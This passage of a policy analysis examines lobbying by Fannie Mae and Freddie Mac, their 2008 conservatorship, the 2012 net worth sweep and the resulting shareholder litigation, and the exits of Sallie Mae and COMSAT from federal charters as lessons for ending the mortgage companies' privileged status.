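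In a November 2004 memo to Raines, Daniel Mudd, then Fannie Mae's chief operating officer, wrote that in the old days "we always won" and that the company could write rules, or have others write them, that worked in its favor. The memo is more convincing than the accounts of former regulators, because Mudd was not writing for an outside audience and they have an interest in blaming lobbyists for their agency's failures.

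Mudd was describing an earlier period, when the companies faced little organized opposition. In 1999, large lenders and mortgage insurers set up a rival lobby, FM Watch, to stop them from expanding into its members' businesses. Those members had plenty of money and their own access to Congress. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still avoided a new law until 2008, perhaps because their influence was exceptional. They may also have benefited from Congress's usual failure to act when two strong lobbies oppose each other, since they wanted the law left as it was.

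Many lawmakers needed no persuading, because home ownership was popular with voters and with presidents of both parties. Clinton launched an initiative to raise it, and George W. Bush proposed letting some first-time buyers borrow with no down payment. Three Republican members of the Commission, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, held policymakers responsible for using the government's power to mix a public purpose with private gain. On that view, Congress was getting the cheaper mortgages it wanted, with no cost in the budget, and lobbyists were encouraging it to keep an arrangement it already liked.

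Money did not always determine a lawmaker's position. Senator John McCain signed Hagel's letter and co-sponsored the bill despite his ties to Rick Davis, who ran the Homeownership Alliance and managed McCain's 2008 presidential campaign. Davis or his lobbying firm had received more than $2 million from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac since 2000.

In *The Political Economy of the Subprime Mortgage Credit Expansion* (2013), Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi found that from 2002 the mortgage industry directed more of its campaign contributions to representatives of districts with many subprime borrowers. Over the following years, both the contributions and the share of subprime borrowers in a district became better predictors of how its representative voted on housing bills. In an earlier study of votes in 2008, the three found that representatives were more likely to support help for homeowners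 if defaults had risen sharply in their districts.

These results suggest that lawmakers responded to voters as well as to donors, but they provide little evidence about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in particular, because the industry's contributions included money from lenders that opposed the two companies. Donors also tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, so a link between money and votes doesn't prove that the money changed any votes.

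Lobbying therefore convincingly explains why OFHEO had weak powers in 1992 and why Congress failed to strengthen them during the 1990s, when the companies had few organized opponents. It explains less of the failure to enact reform in 2005. By then the House was willing to pass a bill, and disagreement between the White House and Congress over the companies' portfolios did at least as much as lobbying to prevent reform.

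### Who lobbied after 2008

When FHFA took control of the companies in September 2008, it banned them from lobbying and making campaign contributions, which shut down one of the largest lobbying operations in Washington almost at once. According to the Furman Center article, the companies' executives needed FHFA's permission to meet elected officials, and FHFA staff attended the meetings to make sure nobody lobbied.

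Other groups quickly sought to influence the companies' future. In a 2015 investigation, The New York Times reported that the Mortgage Bankers Association, a lenders' trade group, had formed a 22-member council made up mostly of large banks and mortgage insurers. In 2009 the council proposed replacing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with new private companies whose securities the government would guarantee. The new companies would build on assets taken from the old ones, including their software for assessing loans.

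The people involved moved between the government and the industry much as they had before 2008. Michael Berman, who led the council, later became an adviser to the housing secretary. David Stevens, a federal housing official, helped design the Obama administration's February 2011 plan to wind down the two companies. About a month later, he agreed to become the association's chief executive. He met or talked with housing policy officials 19 times between February 2012 and April 2015.

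Such records show that Stevens had access, but not how much difference it made. Reducing the taxpayer's risk was a respectable reason to replace the companies, and officials might have reached the same plan without the banks' help. Congress did not pass the law the banks wanted. A similar Senate bill, known as Johnson-Crapo after its sponsors, passed the Banking Committee 13 to 9 in May 2014 but never reached the floor because too few Democrats supported it.

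Investors lobbied against winding down Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which would have left their shares worth little. Hedge funds had bought the shares very cheaply after the rescue, hoping the government would one day return the companies' profits to shareholders. Institutional Investor reports that Bill Ackman's fund, Pershing Square, built a stake of about 11 percent in each company, and that the investor John Paulson met members of the Senate Banking Committee to argue for privatization.

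These investors still have much to gain from the terms of a sale. According to the Furman Center article, a leading Wall Street investor has proposed cutting the companies' capital requirement by more than 40 percent, from $300 billion to less than $180 billion. FHFA's ban on lobbying by the companies stopped only part of the pressure for weaker rules, because their shareholders could still lobby for the cut.

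### Restrictions a charter can include

FHFA could ban lobbying easily because it controlled both companies. A charter for a privately owned company would have to respect the First Amendment right to petition the government, though Congress has more freedom when it sets conditions on a benefit. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a law that denies a valuable tax status to charities that do substantial lobbying. But those charities could still lobby through a separate affiliate, so a complete ban might not survive in court. It would be easier to defend a narrower rule that bars the company from spending its own money on lobbying or campaigns while it holds federal privileges.

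A ban also has to account for substitutes for the activity it prohibits. Freddie Mac could not legally contribute to candidates, so it organized fundraising dinners where other people contributed. To influence senators without being seen, it hired consultants to find the senators' friends and donors. A useful ban would cover fundraising, paid campaigns aimed at voters, payments to advocacy groups and consulting fees for former officials. Congress would still need information from the company, which could provide it in public testimony and published letters.

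Requiring disclosure is cheaper and easier to defend in court. Federal lobbying law did not require every consultant, or even every lobbyist, to register. In 2006 Freddie Mac paid $11.7 million to 52 outside lobbyists and consultants, many of whom never appeared in public filings, according to ProPublica. A charter could require the company to publish every payment meant to influence policy, including research contracts and charitable grants, and to name the recipient. Under such a rule, senators would have known who was behind the calls in 2005. But disclosure would not be enough, because Congress left the companies alone even though most of their lobbying was already public.

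Congress could also charter several competing companies. If ten companies shared the benefits of lobbying equally, each would receive a tenth of what a campaign won and would have more reason to let the others pay for it. Competitors might also report one another's abuses. But companies with the same privileges have a common interest in keeping them, and they can share the cost of lobbying through a trade association, as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did in the Homeownership Alliance. Adding competitors later is difficult. In 2019 the Treasury proposed letting FHFA license rivals to the two companies, but this requires a new law, and the Cato Institute article predicts that the incumbents will dominate for decades even if Congress passes one.

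A fixed renewal date would make it harder for the company to keep its privileges. The charters of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had no expiry date, so the companies only had to prevent change, and 41 senators were enough to block a bill. If their privileges had expired every ten years, they would have needed a majority of the House, usually 60 senators and the president's signature to keep them. But every renewal also gives the company a reason to lobby as hard as it can and gives lawmakers an occasion to ask it for money. The charter of the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that helps foreign customers buy American goods, lapsed for five months in 2015, and Congress restored it after business groups campaigned for its renewal.

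The most dependable approach is to reduce the value of the privileges the company lobbies to protect. If Congress had charged for the guarantee and required more capital, so that the privileges were worth $500 million a year to shareholders and managers instead of $10 billion, the same $22.7 million of lobbying would have had to cut the chance of losing them by about 4.5 percentage points to pay for itself. The company would then lobby over the size of the charge, which is a good reason to have the regulator set it by a published formula instead of leaving it to a yearly vote.

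## Handling failure and dividing the losses

In September 2008 the government had to decide who would absorb the losses of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home mortgages. It let the shareholders lose nearly everything, protected every bondholder and covered the shortfall with public money. In 2012 it changed the terms so that the Treasury also took nearly all the profits, and a federal appeals court was still ruling on that change in July 2026.

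### July to September 2008

Shares in both companies fell from between $25 and $30 in April 2008 to below $10 in mid-July, according to Frame and colleagues. The low price made new capital expensive, but the companies' debts were a more urgent danger. About $566 billion was due within a year, so they had to borrow an average of $11 billion a week to replace it. If lenders had stopped, both companies could have defaulted quickly, even though their accounts still showed positive capital.

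Bond buyers wanted to know whether the government would protect them. Foreign official institutions, mainly central banks, held almost $1 trillion of the companies' bonds and mortgage-backed securities, so a default would also have been a diplomatic problem. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson later wrote that he learned in Beijing that Russian officials had proposed to China that the two countries sell large holdings together to force Washington to back the companies openly.

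In March William Dudley of the New York Fed had pressed the Treasury to make the guarantee explicit, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Robert Steel, a Treasury undersecretary, objected that this would "double the size of the U.S. debt in one fell swoop". In July Paulson instead asked Congress for the power to invest in the companies without limit, comparing it to a bazooka that he might never have to use if people knew he had it. The act of 30 July gave the Treasury that power until the end of 2009.

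A threat of this kind can stop a panic, in which lenders abandon a sound company because they expect other lenders to, but it does less for a company that cannot cover its losses. The Treasury, FHFA, the Federal Reserve and the investment bank Morgan Stanley began reviewing the companies' finances as soon as the law passed. In early August both companies reported more capital than the legal minimum, but much of it was deferred tax assets, and at market prices Freddie Mac's assets were worth less than its debts. The law may even have discouraged private investors, who now had to expect that the Treasury would step in and rank ahead of them.

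FHFA took control on 6 September with the consent of both boards, and both companies immediately got new chief executives and directors. The next day Paulson, FHFA's director James Lockhart and Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke announced that the Treasury would supply capital, lend to the companies if necessary and buy their mortgage-backed securities. The Treasury never made the loans, but it bought $225 billion of the securities and sold them in 2011 and 2012.

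### Why officials chose conservatorship

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are exempt from the bankruptcy code, so FHFA had to use either conservatorship or the receivership power it had gained five weeks earlier. A receiver would have moved each company's good assets into a new, temporary company with the same charter. The bad assets would have stayed behind, and the old company's investors would have absorbed the loss in reverse order of seniority, starting with the common shareholders.

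Suppose Fannie Mae's eventual loss was $100 billion. In June 2008 it reported $41.2 billion of shareholders' capital and $9 billion of subordinated debt.

| Who bears the loss | Receivership without public money | Conservatorship with Treasury capital |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $41.2 billion | $41.2 billion |
| Subordinated bondholders | $9.0 billion | Nothing |
| Other creditors | $49.8 billion | Nothing |
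| Treasury | Nothing | $58.8 billion |

Officials did not want creditors to lose anything during a financial crisis. Banks, insurers and securities dealers held large amounts of the companies' debt and used it as collateral for short-term loans. Losses on that debt could have forced some of them to sell other assets or fail.

This explains why officials used public money, but it doesn't fully explain why they chose conservatorship, because the Treasury could also have protected creditors by putting capital into the new companies. Frame and colleagues give several other reasons. The law required the government to sell a new company within two years, or five with extensions, and nobody knew how far house prices would fall, so a company sold too early might have failed again. FHFA would also have had one business day to decide which derivatives contracts to move to the new company, and some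 counterparties could then have ended their contracts, a right they did not have under conservatorship. Conservatorship also left receivership available later.

Later results support the argument about uncertainty. The companies' investment portfolios lost $83 billion in 2008 but made a total of $2 billion from 2008 through 2011. A receiver who valued those assets in the fall of 2008 would have charged investors for losses that later disappeared, although the rescue and the Federal Reserve's purchases of mortgage-backed securities helped prices recover.

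Officials also considered two alternatives. Buying the companies' outstanding securities would have cost up to $5 trillion, and the companies would still have been insolvent. Nationalizing them would have given the administration more control but brought them onto the government's balance sheet, and President Bush's officials opposed it.

Paulson called conservatorship a "time out" that would make Congress decide what to do with the companies. Unlike receivership, it had no deadline and no procedure for ending the old shareholders' claims. The old shares survived, so hedge funds could later buy them and lobby or sue for a better outcome.

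### The Treasury's terms

The Treasury promised to keep each company's net worth from going negative. If a company ended a quarter with assets of $880 billion and debts of $890 billion, the Treasury would pay it $10 billion, which would bring its net worth back to zero but leave no cushion against the next loss. In December 2009 the Treasury suspended the limit on this support through 2012. The limit had by then reached $200 billion for each company.

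In return, the Treasury received senior preferred shares, which rank ahead of all other shares but behind all the companies' debt. Each company gave it $1 billion of these shares at the start, and every dollar the company drew added a dollar to their face value. If the company is sold or wound up, the Treasury must receive this face value, called the liquidation preference, before other shareholders get anything.

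The shares paid a dividend of 10 percent a year, so a company that had drawn $50 billion owed $5 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) explained in 2020 that dividends did not reduce the face value of the shares, so the company owed the same amount the next year. The agreements did not provide for the companies to buy the shares back. In the early years the companies did not earn enough to pay the dividend. Of the $187.5 billion they drew through 2011, about $36 billion in effect went back to the Treasury as dividends.

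The Treasury also received warrants to buy 79.9 percent of each company's common stock for a nominal price until 7 September 2028. The warrants entitled it to most of any recovery in the stock's value, on top of what the preferred shares paid it for the money it put in.

The companies were also supposed to make a fourth payment, a quarterly fee for the Treasury's promise of funds, including funds they had not drawn. The Treasury waived the fee every time and suspended it in 2012. Under the agreements, the companies also needed the Treasury's approval to pay other dividends, issue shares or leave conservatorship for anything other than receivership.

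### Who lost and who was protected

| Holder | What they held in mid-2008 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Common shareholders | Shares worth about $60 each the previous fall | Price soon fell below $1 |
| Preferred shareholders | $35.8 billion, by the companies' accounts | Similar losses |
| Subordinated bondholders | $13.5 billion | Payments continued |
| Other bondholders | $1.6 trillion | Payments continued |
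| Owners of guaranteed securities | $3.7 trillion | Payments continued |

Some of the preferred shareholders were community banks, and several got into financial trouble when they had to write down the shares. If regulators let banks hold a hybrid company's shares, the company's failure can therefore spread to the banks, even when the government protects the company's debt.

On the first trading day after the announcement, the extra interest that investors demanded over Treasury bonds fell by about 30 basis points on Fannie Mae's five-year debt and 50 on the companies' mortgage-backed securities. Mortgage rates fell by about 40 basis points within a week. Movements this large suggest that investors had come to doubt the implicit guarantee over the summer, and that the rescue removed much of the doubt. Yields rose again later that fall after Lehman Brothers failed. Frame and colleagues attribute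 this mainly to a general rush for cash. The Federal Reserve responded in November by announcing that it would buy up to $600 billion of the companies' securities.

Investors who had ignored the disclaimer of government backing in every prospectus were right, and those who had demanded extra interest for the risk of default collected it without suffering a loss. Any future government that denies backing a company of this size will have to persuade people who remember the 2008 rescue. The protection of subordinated bondholders is the clearest evidence of the government's backing, because it could have let their $13.5 billion of debt default with little risk to the financial system.

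### What the rescue achieved

In 2015, Frame and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Atlanta, judged the rescue against five aims and concluded that it largely met three: the companies kept guaranteeing mortgages, their main creditors avoided losses, and their shareholders lost nearly everything. From 2008 to 2013 the two companies guaranteed around 60 percent of new mortgages, while private firms' share of mortgage securities stayed close to zero. The economists' one reservation about these three aims was that subordinated bondholders should probably have lost money too.

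They were less satisfied with how the companies served the wider economy. Lockhart said FHFA's top goal as conservator was to conserve the companies' assets. The companies therefore pressed lenders to buy back defaulted loans that had not met the rules for sale. Fannie Mae returned 3.7 percent of the single-family loans it had acquired between 2005 and 2008. The buybacks recovered money, but lenders became wary of making new loans that the companies might later return.

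FHFA also refused to let the companies forgive part of borrowers' debts. At the end of 2009, about 11.3 million mortgages, or 24 percent, exceeded the value of the house. In 2010 the Treasury began a program to reduce such debts. If a family owed $300,000 on a house worth $220,000, cutting the loan to $230,000 might prevent a default that would cost the company more than the $70,000 forgiven. FHFA kept the companies out of the program because it feared that other borrowers would stop paying to qualify. Economists still disagree about how well debt reduction works. Timothy Geithner, Paulson's successor, was struck by "how little actual authority we had" over companies that depended on the Treasury's cash.

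FHFA's caution also protected taxpayers, because the Treasury covered the companies' losses. The 2008 law did not settle the dispute over which public purpose should come first. A drafter could state whether a conservator should put the company's finances or the wider economy first, and who decides when the two conflict.

The rescue failed most clearly at its fifth aim, which was to prompt Congress to reform the system. The economists' favorable findings warrant some care because the Federal Reserve took part in the rescue they were evaluating, and because nobody can observe what receivership would have done. But the short-term evidence is strong, and the economists criticized the government's record on reform as a striking failure.

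### The 2012 sweep

On 17 August 2012 the Treasury and FHFA replaced the 10 percent dividend with the net worth sweep. Each quarter, each company would pay the Treasury any net worth above a small reserve, which started at $3 billion and was due to shrink over time.

Fannie Mae (2026) earned $4.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This example compares that quarter with a hypothetical weaker one in which it earns $1 billion. Fannie Mae drew $116.1 billion in the rescue, so a 10 percent dividend comes to about $2.9 billion a quarter. The example assumes that Fannie Mae starts with no net worth under the old terms and with exactly its permitted reserve under the sweep.

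| Terms | Profit of $4.2 billion | Profit of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent dividend | Pays $2.9 billion and keeps $1.3 billion | Pays $2.9 billion after drawing $1.9 billion from the Treasury |
| Net worth sweep | Pays $4.2 billion and keeps nothing | Pays $1 billion and draws nothing |
| Terms in 2026 | Keeps $4.2 billion, but the Treasury's claim grows by $4.2 billion | Keeps $1 billion, but the Treasury's claim grows by $1 billion |

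The weaker quarter shows the government's main reason for the change. Under the old terms, the company had to borrow from the Treasury to pay the Treasury, and the extra $1.9 billion raised its future dividends by $190 million a year. The limit on the Treasury's promised support was also due to return after 2012, so each such payment would have used up some of the money meant to reassure bondholders. The Treasury also said it wanted to wind down both companies faster.

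Under the old terms, a company that earned more than the dividend could rebuild its capital and might eventually pay other shareholders. Shareholders objected that the sweep ended that possibility just as the companies were recovering. Two weeks before the announcement, the Treasury and FHFA received a report showing that the companies' latest quarterly profits had exceeded the dividend, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. Federal Housing Finance Agency*, published by FindLaw. In 2013 both companies counted their deferred tax assets as valuable again, which gave Fannie Mae a profit of $58.7 billion in a single quarter. The two companies paid the Treasury $130 billion that year, compared with the $19 billion they would have paid under the old dividend.

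Circular payments alone don't justify the sweep. The original agreements let a company skip the cash dividend if the Treasury's claim grew at 12 percent a year instead. That would have stopped the borrowing and left the companies some profit in good years. But the claim would have doubled in about six years at that rate, which could have left shareholders with little anyway. The government's aim of winding the companies down explains the sweep better, because a company that can't keep its profits can't rebuild the capital it needs to leave government control. In the government's favor, the sweep also replaced the fee that the Treasury had never collected, and taxpayers were bearing nearly all the risk of further losses.

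FHFA signed the change for the companies and the Treasury signed as their investor, so no one in the negotiation represented the other shareholders. A charter that specifies in advance how a rescued company will divide its later profits would leave less to be decided this way.

### The shareholders' damages

In *Collins v. Yellen* the Supreme Court rejected the claim that FHFA had exceeded its powers, but a contract claim based on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing survived. The covenant bars a party with discretion under a contract from using that discretion arbitrarily or unreasonably to deprive the other side of what it reasonably expected.

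The first jury could not agree in 2022. On 14 August 2023, a second found for the shareholders and awarded $612.4 million, and interest brought the judgment to $812 million. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to set aside the verdict in March 2025. The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the judgment on 24 July 2026, according to Orrick's *D.C. Circuit affirms $812M judgment against FHFA over Net Worth Sweep* (2026).

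The award went to holders of preferred shares in both companies and of common shares in Freddie Mac. Their lawyers based the damages on the fall of about $1.6 billion in the companies' stock market value on the day of the announcement. The trial judge did not let them claim the dividends they might eventually have received. The right to damages passed to anyone who later bought the shares, so an investor who sold at the lower price the following week got nothing.

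FHFA argued that the 2008 Act let it act in its own best interests, and that shareholders should have expected it to do so. The appeals court replied that broad discretion is all the more reason to require good faith. Abboud observes in *D.C. Circuit Review* that Congress presumably gave FHFA such wide power to prevent friction, but that the power caused friction in this case.

The ruling protects future investors less than the size of the award suggests. The shareholders argued in part that they could not have expected the sweep because it was unprecedented. The court noted that people who buy new shares after 2012 could not make that argument about a second sweep.

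The judgment was also small compared with what the government gained. By the end of 2022 the companies had paid $151.2 billion more than they would have under the old dividend, and the $812 million judgment was about half of one percent of that. One group of shareholders sought $48 billion in restitution or related damages. The appeals court refused both, rejecting restitution because it would have interfered with FHFA's authority as conservator. Orrick's *Federal appellate sides with Fannie and Freddie in shareholder suit* (2025) reported that, in a separate case, another appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim that the sweep had taken private property without compensation.

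### Whether taxpayers made a profit

The Treasury put in about $191 billion, nearly all of it by early 2012. By the end of 2019 the companies had paid it $301 billion in dividends, according to CBO. In cash, taxpayers were about $110 billion ahead.

A dollar paid in 2009 is worth more than a dollar received in 2019, so the cash total needs an adjustment for time. If every payment above the 10 percent dividend had gone toward repaying the Treasury, $111 billion would have been repaid in 2013. On the published totals, the balance would still have been more than $40 billion at the end of 2014 but would have reached zero in about 2018. By this rough calculation, the Treasury recovered its money and earned at least 10 percent a year on it. This is the shareholders' best argument, and it has grown stronger since Frame and colleagues rejected the idea of repayment in 2015.

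They objected to the risk the Treasury took, and the companies' later payments don't show that the risk was worth taking. Suppose that in September 2008 there were two equally likely outcomes. In one, the companies would recover and pay the Treasury $300 billion for its $190 billion. In the other, house prices would keep falling and the Treasury would get back only $50 billion. The average is $175 billion, less than the Treasury put in. If the companies then recovered, the Treasury would show a $110 billion profit, even though the investment was a bad bargain when it made it.

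Nobody can calculate the exact price of that risk because the real odds are unknown, but the Treasury seems to have undercharged. It never collected the fee for its promise, $254 billion of which was still unused at the end of 2019. The promise also let the companies borrow cheaply, so some of the profits they paid to the Treasury came from the government's own backing.

Taxpayers therefore made a cash profit, even after a 10 percent charge for the use of their money. This profit does not show that the guarantee was free or that the Treasury priced it fairly. The Treasury also still owns preferred shares and warrants, whose value depends on how the conservatorships end.

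### Why the budget counts differ

Frame and colleagues report that the Treasury chose 79.9 percent for the warrants so that it would not have to add the companies' assets and debts to the government's own. Keeping Fannie Mae off the government's books had also been an attraction of selling it to private shareholders in 1968. After the rescue, the administration continued to record only the Treasury's cash transactions with the companies.

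After consulting the House and Senate budget committees, CBO began counting Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as part of the government. It based the decision on who controlled the companies and who would gain or lose from them. FHFA ran them, and the preferred shares and warrants gave the government effective ownership. For most years in its projections, CBO estimates the lifetime cost of the guarantees the companies will make that year, using the price a private investor would charge to bear the risk. For the current year, it uses the administration's cash method so that its totals are comparable with the administration's.

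The methods can give opposite results. Suppose the companies' new guarantees in one year have an expected cost of $3 billion at market prices, and the companies pay the Treasury $15 billion in dividends. CBO's projection would show a $3 billion cost, while the administration's budget would show $15 billion in income.

CBO's method is better for judging the rescue, because it records the cost of a guarantee when the government takes on the risk. The cash method is easier to check and requires no estimate of the price of risk, but it makes the companies look most valuable to the government when few borrowers are defaulting. The cash method also affects decisions about the companies' future. In September 2019 the Treasury raised the limit on the capital they could keep from $6 billion to $45 billion. In the administration's cash accounts, that meant up to $39 billion less income. CBO recorded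 only a small cost, for the extra capital the government now stood to lose.

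## Planning how the charter ends

The charters of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have no end date, and both companies are still in conservatorship after 18 years. Two other hybrid companies, the student loan buyer Sallie Mae and the satellite company COMSAT, gave up their federal privileges without needing a rescue. By then, competitors could already do the same work.

### Why Sallie Mae's managers wanted to leave

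Congress set up Sallie Mae in the early 1970s to buy student loans from banks, giving them cash to make more. By the mid-1990s many other firms were doing this. American Banker's *Sallie Mae Shifting Gears For Move to Private Sector* reports that student lending had grown from about $1 billion to about $30 billion, and that 42 other buyers competed for the loans. Lenders could also raise money by turning their loans into securities.

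In 1993 the government also became a competitor, when the Clinton administration introduced a program of lending directly to students. The program threatened to take as much as 60 percent of the market by 1998 from the banks that sold loans to Sallie Mae. Sallie Mae's shareholders suffered heavy losses. According to a White House memo held by the Clinton Library, the chief executive, Larry Hough, proposed to protect them by ending the company's GSE status.

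Congress also began charging Sallie Mae for the implied guarantee in 1993. The fee was 30 basis points a year on newly bought loans, or $30 million a year on $10 billion of them. CBO later estimated that the housing GSEs could borrow 41 basis points more cheaply than similar firms. If Sallie Mae's advantage was about the same, the fee offset nearly three-quarters of it.

Stricter supervision was another worry. Sallie Mae had no safety regulator or capital requirement, and GAO wanted a regulator that could fine the company and remove its officers. Sallie Mae objected that more regulation would "stifle creativity", according to LittleSis' *Sallie Mae and Government Accountability Office have/had a generic relationship*, an entry in a database of links between powerful organizations.

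The charter was therefore becoming less valuable to Sallie Mae's owners, and it tied them to a business the government was entering itself. According to American Banker, the fee was what finally led Sallie Mae to give up the charter. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac paid no such fee before 2008, so their owners did not have this reason to give up their charters.

### How the 1996 law separated old debt from new business

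Congress passed the exit law in September 1996. The law, codified as *Reorganization of Student Loan Marketing Association through formation of Holding Company*, allowed Sallie Mae's shareholders to vote to exchange their shares for shares in a new parent company with no federal privileges. The employees would move to the parent, and the old GSE would become a subsidiary that kept the student loans and the bonds that funded them. Those bonds would keep their legal privileges.

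For several years, the GSE would belong to a parent company that had to borrow at higher rates. Suppose the GSE could borrow at 5 percent and its parent at 5.4 percent. If the GSE borrowed $10 billion and lent it to the parent at the same rate, the parent would save $40 million a year through a privilege that Congress was trying to end. The law therefore barred the GSE from lending to its parent or guaranteeing the parent's debts. The two companies had to keep separate accounts and offices and deal with each other on market terms. The parent's creditors could not claim the GSE's assets, and the parent had to add capital if the GSE's capital fell below the required level.

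The parent could call itself Sallie Mae but could not put the name on its bonds. Until three years after the GSE dissolved, any document offering the parent's securities had to state that the United States did not guarantee them. The parent's bonds also had none of the legal privileges that made the disclaimer on Fannie Mae's bonds hard to believe.

The Sallie Mae GSE could buy loans until 30 September 2007 and had to dissolve a year later. Before dissolving, it had to put enough cash or federally backed securities into a trust to pay every remaining bond, and its parent had to cover any shortfall. The government would therefore never have to decide whether to back the old debt. Shareholders could not keep the charter by rejecting the plan, because Sallie Mae would then have had to wind up by 2013.

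Sallie Mae paid little to give up its government sponsorship. It gave the District of Columbia warrants to buy 1 percent of its shares at the 1996 price, and it paid $5 million for the right to pass on its name. If it had 50 million shares and the price rose from $70 to $100, the warrants would be worth $15 million. American Banker's *Sallie Mae Points Way for GSEs' Overhaul* describes this "exit fee" as partial compensation for the local taxes the company had not paid.

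In 1997 dissident shareholders fought Sallie Mae's managers over what the company should do once it was private. Los Angeles Times' *Agreement Reached on Sallie Mae* reports that the two sides agreed to hold one vote on privatization and another on rival slates of directors. Shareholders approved privatization. The company then refinanced more than $100 billion of the GSE's assets and set aside money in a trust for the last $1.85 billion of bonds, according to the Reason Foundation's *Sallie Mae Concludes Privatization*. The GSE ended on 29 December 2004, almost four years ahead of schedule according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Successful Privatization of Sallie Mae*.

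Finishing early turned out to be lucky, because the legal deadline fell in September 2008, the month Lehman Brothers failed. A slower company might have had to refinance its last loans when hardly anyone was lending. As a safeguard, the law let the education and treasury secretaries agree to keep the GSE buying loans if lenders ran short of money.

### What the exit depended on

Because Sallie Mae had rivals, students could expect other firms to keep buying their loans. Federal insurance also helped, because investors in securities made from insured student loans relied more on the government's promise to cover defaults than on Sallie Mae's own standing. Most mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy have no federal insurance, so investors depend on the companies' guarantee.

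Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are also far larger than Sallie Mae was. Their obligations in 2008 were about 115 times Sallie Mae's $47 billion in assets in 1997. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Is Sallie Mae a Model for GSE Privatization?* reports analysts' view that Sallie Mae also benefited from seeming younger, less dominant and less controversial.

Some of Sallie Mae's rivals did badly during the transition. Federal Financial Analytics, a consulting firm whose clients included some of these rivals, recalls that they had to retreat because Sallie Mae had escaped its charter's limits while still borrowing as a GSE. The firm is defending its clients, but the complaint is plausible because the law let the GSE keep buying loans with cheap debt for up to a decade. Stanton (2008) argues in *Reducing government involvement in a market* that a government must guard against distorting a market even as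 it withdraws from it.

Sallie Mae also kept receiving federal help. The National Consumer Law Center's *The Sallie Mae Saga* (2023) cites a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren listing some of it. The company borrowed billions of dollars at very low rates through the Federal Home Loan Bank of Des Moines, and it made $605 million in 2009 and 2010 by selling government-guaranteed loans to the government. The 1996 law ended the implied guarantee of Sallie Mae's own bonds, which was the largest risk to taxpayers, but left other subsidies in place.

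### Why COMSAT never needed a rescue

Congress chartered the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, in 1962 to help build a worldwide satellite network. Telephone and telegraph companies could own up to half of its shares, and public investors owned the rest. Each group elected six of the 15 directors, and the president appointed the other three. COMSAT's main privilege was being the only American member of Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, which it also managed until the 1970s. American phone companies that wanted to use Intelsat's satellites had to go through COMSAT.

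COMSAT raised $200 million from shareholders in 1964, before it had a commercial satellite in orbit. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated its prices, and the 1962 act required the FCC to approve its borrowing and any later share issues. COMSAT therefore could not grow on cheap debt as Fannie Mae did.

If a $100 million satellite failed, Intelsat's members shared the loss, and COMSAT's shareholders bore its part. They also bore the loss when COMSAT gave up a costly plan for satellite television in the 1980s. COMSAT had no huge short-term debt that lenders could refuse to renew. If it had gone bankrupt, someone else could have operated the working satellites it left in orbit, so the government could have let it fail. The presidential appointees on its board probably explain little of the difference, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had them too.

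COMSAT is weaker evidence on how to plan an exit, because its charter had no end date either. Private satellites and undersea fiber-optic cables reduced its advantage from the 1980s onward. In 1998 the defense company Lockheed Martin agreed to buy it, but the 1962 act limited how much of COMSAT anyone could own. Lockheed could not complete the purchase until August 2000, after Congress removed the limits that March. Ownership limits can keep a chartered company independent, but the charter should specify when they end, because otherwise a later Congress can block a sale by not repealing them.

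### Failed plans for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Proposals to cut the two companies' federal ties predate the conservatorships. *Privatizing a Government Sponsored Enterprise*, a study of Sallie Mae's exit, reports that HUD examined the idea in the early 1980s and again in the mid-1990s, and Freddie Mac's advisory committee discussed it in 1986.

After 2008 the main disagreement was over what should replace Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. At a 2013 hearing of the House Financial Services Committee, its chairman, Jeb Hensarling, quoted FHFA's acting director as admitting that there had been "little meaningful progress" in nearly five years. Hensarling's bill would have wound the companies down within about five years and left most of the mortgage market without a federal guarantee. It passed the committee but never reached the House floor.

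Senators Bob Corker and Mark Warner proposed a federal guarantee that year, and the Johnson-Crapo bill adopted much of their plan in 2014. Private investors would have borne losses on each pool of mortgages up to 10 percent of its value, and a new federal insurer would have covered the rest for a fee. On $100 billion of mortgages, private investors would have lost $10 billion before the government paid anything. The 1992 law required $450 million of capital to guarantee the same amount.

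Neither bill became law. Many House Republicans objected to any permanent guarantee, while many Democrats feared that the replacements would neglect poorer borrowers. Congress was also under little pressure to agree, since mortgages remained available and the two companies were paying the Treasury large sums.

The first Trump administration tried to act without Congress. The Congressional Budget Office's *Effects of Recapitalizing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Through Administrative Actions* analyzed a plan in which the companies would first keep all their profits and then sell new stock. The companies have kept their profits since 2019 but have not yet sold any stock.

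In May 2025 President Trump promised to take the companies public while keeping the government's "implicit GUARANTEES". A guarantee that the president announces is no longer quite implicit, but it still gives bondholders no legal claim. The Real Deal's *Trump to privatize Fannie, Freddie* (2025) reports that the Mortgage Bankers Association asked for an explicit guarantee.

The expected date of a share sale then kept slipping. Investors first hoped for one in 2025. In December, Fortune's *Privatizing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac the wrong way* (2025) warned against a hasty sale that could come by the second quarter of 2026. In March 2026 the companies' shares were down about 70 percent in six months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fannie and Freddie Shares Tank as Doubt Swirls About Trump Plans* (2026).

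In June Trump said the two companies were worth $1 trillion together. The Real Deal's *Trump claims Fannie, Freddie are worth combined $1T* (2026) reported that analysts at the investment bank KBW put their fair value at $200 billion to $250 billion. The difference matters because the Treasury's senior preferred shares entitled it, by early 2026, to $400 billion before other shareholders received anything, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Future of Housing Finance*. The Treasury also has warrants for 79.9 percent of the common stock.

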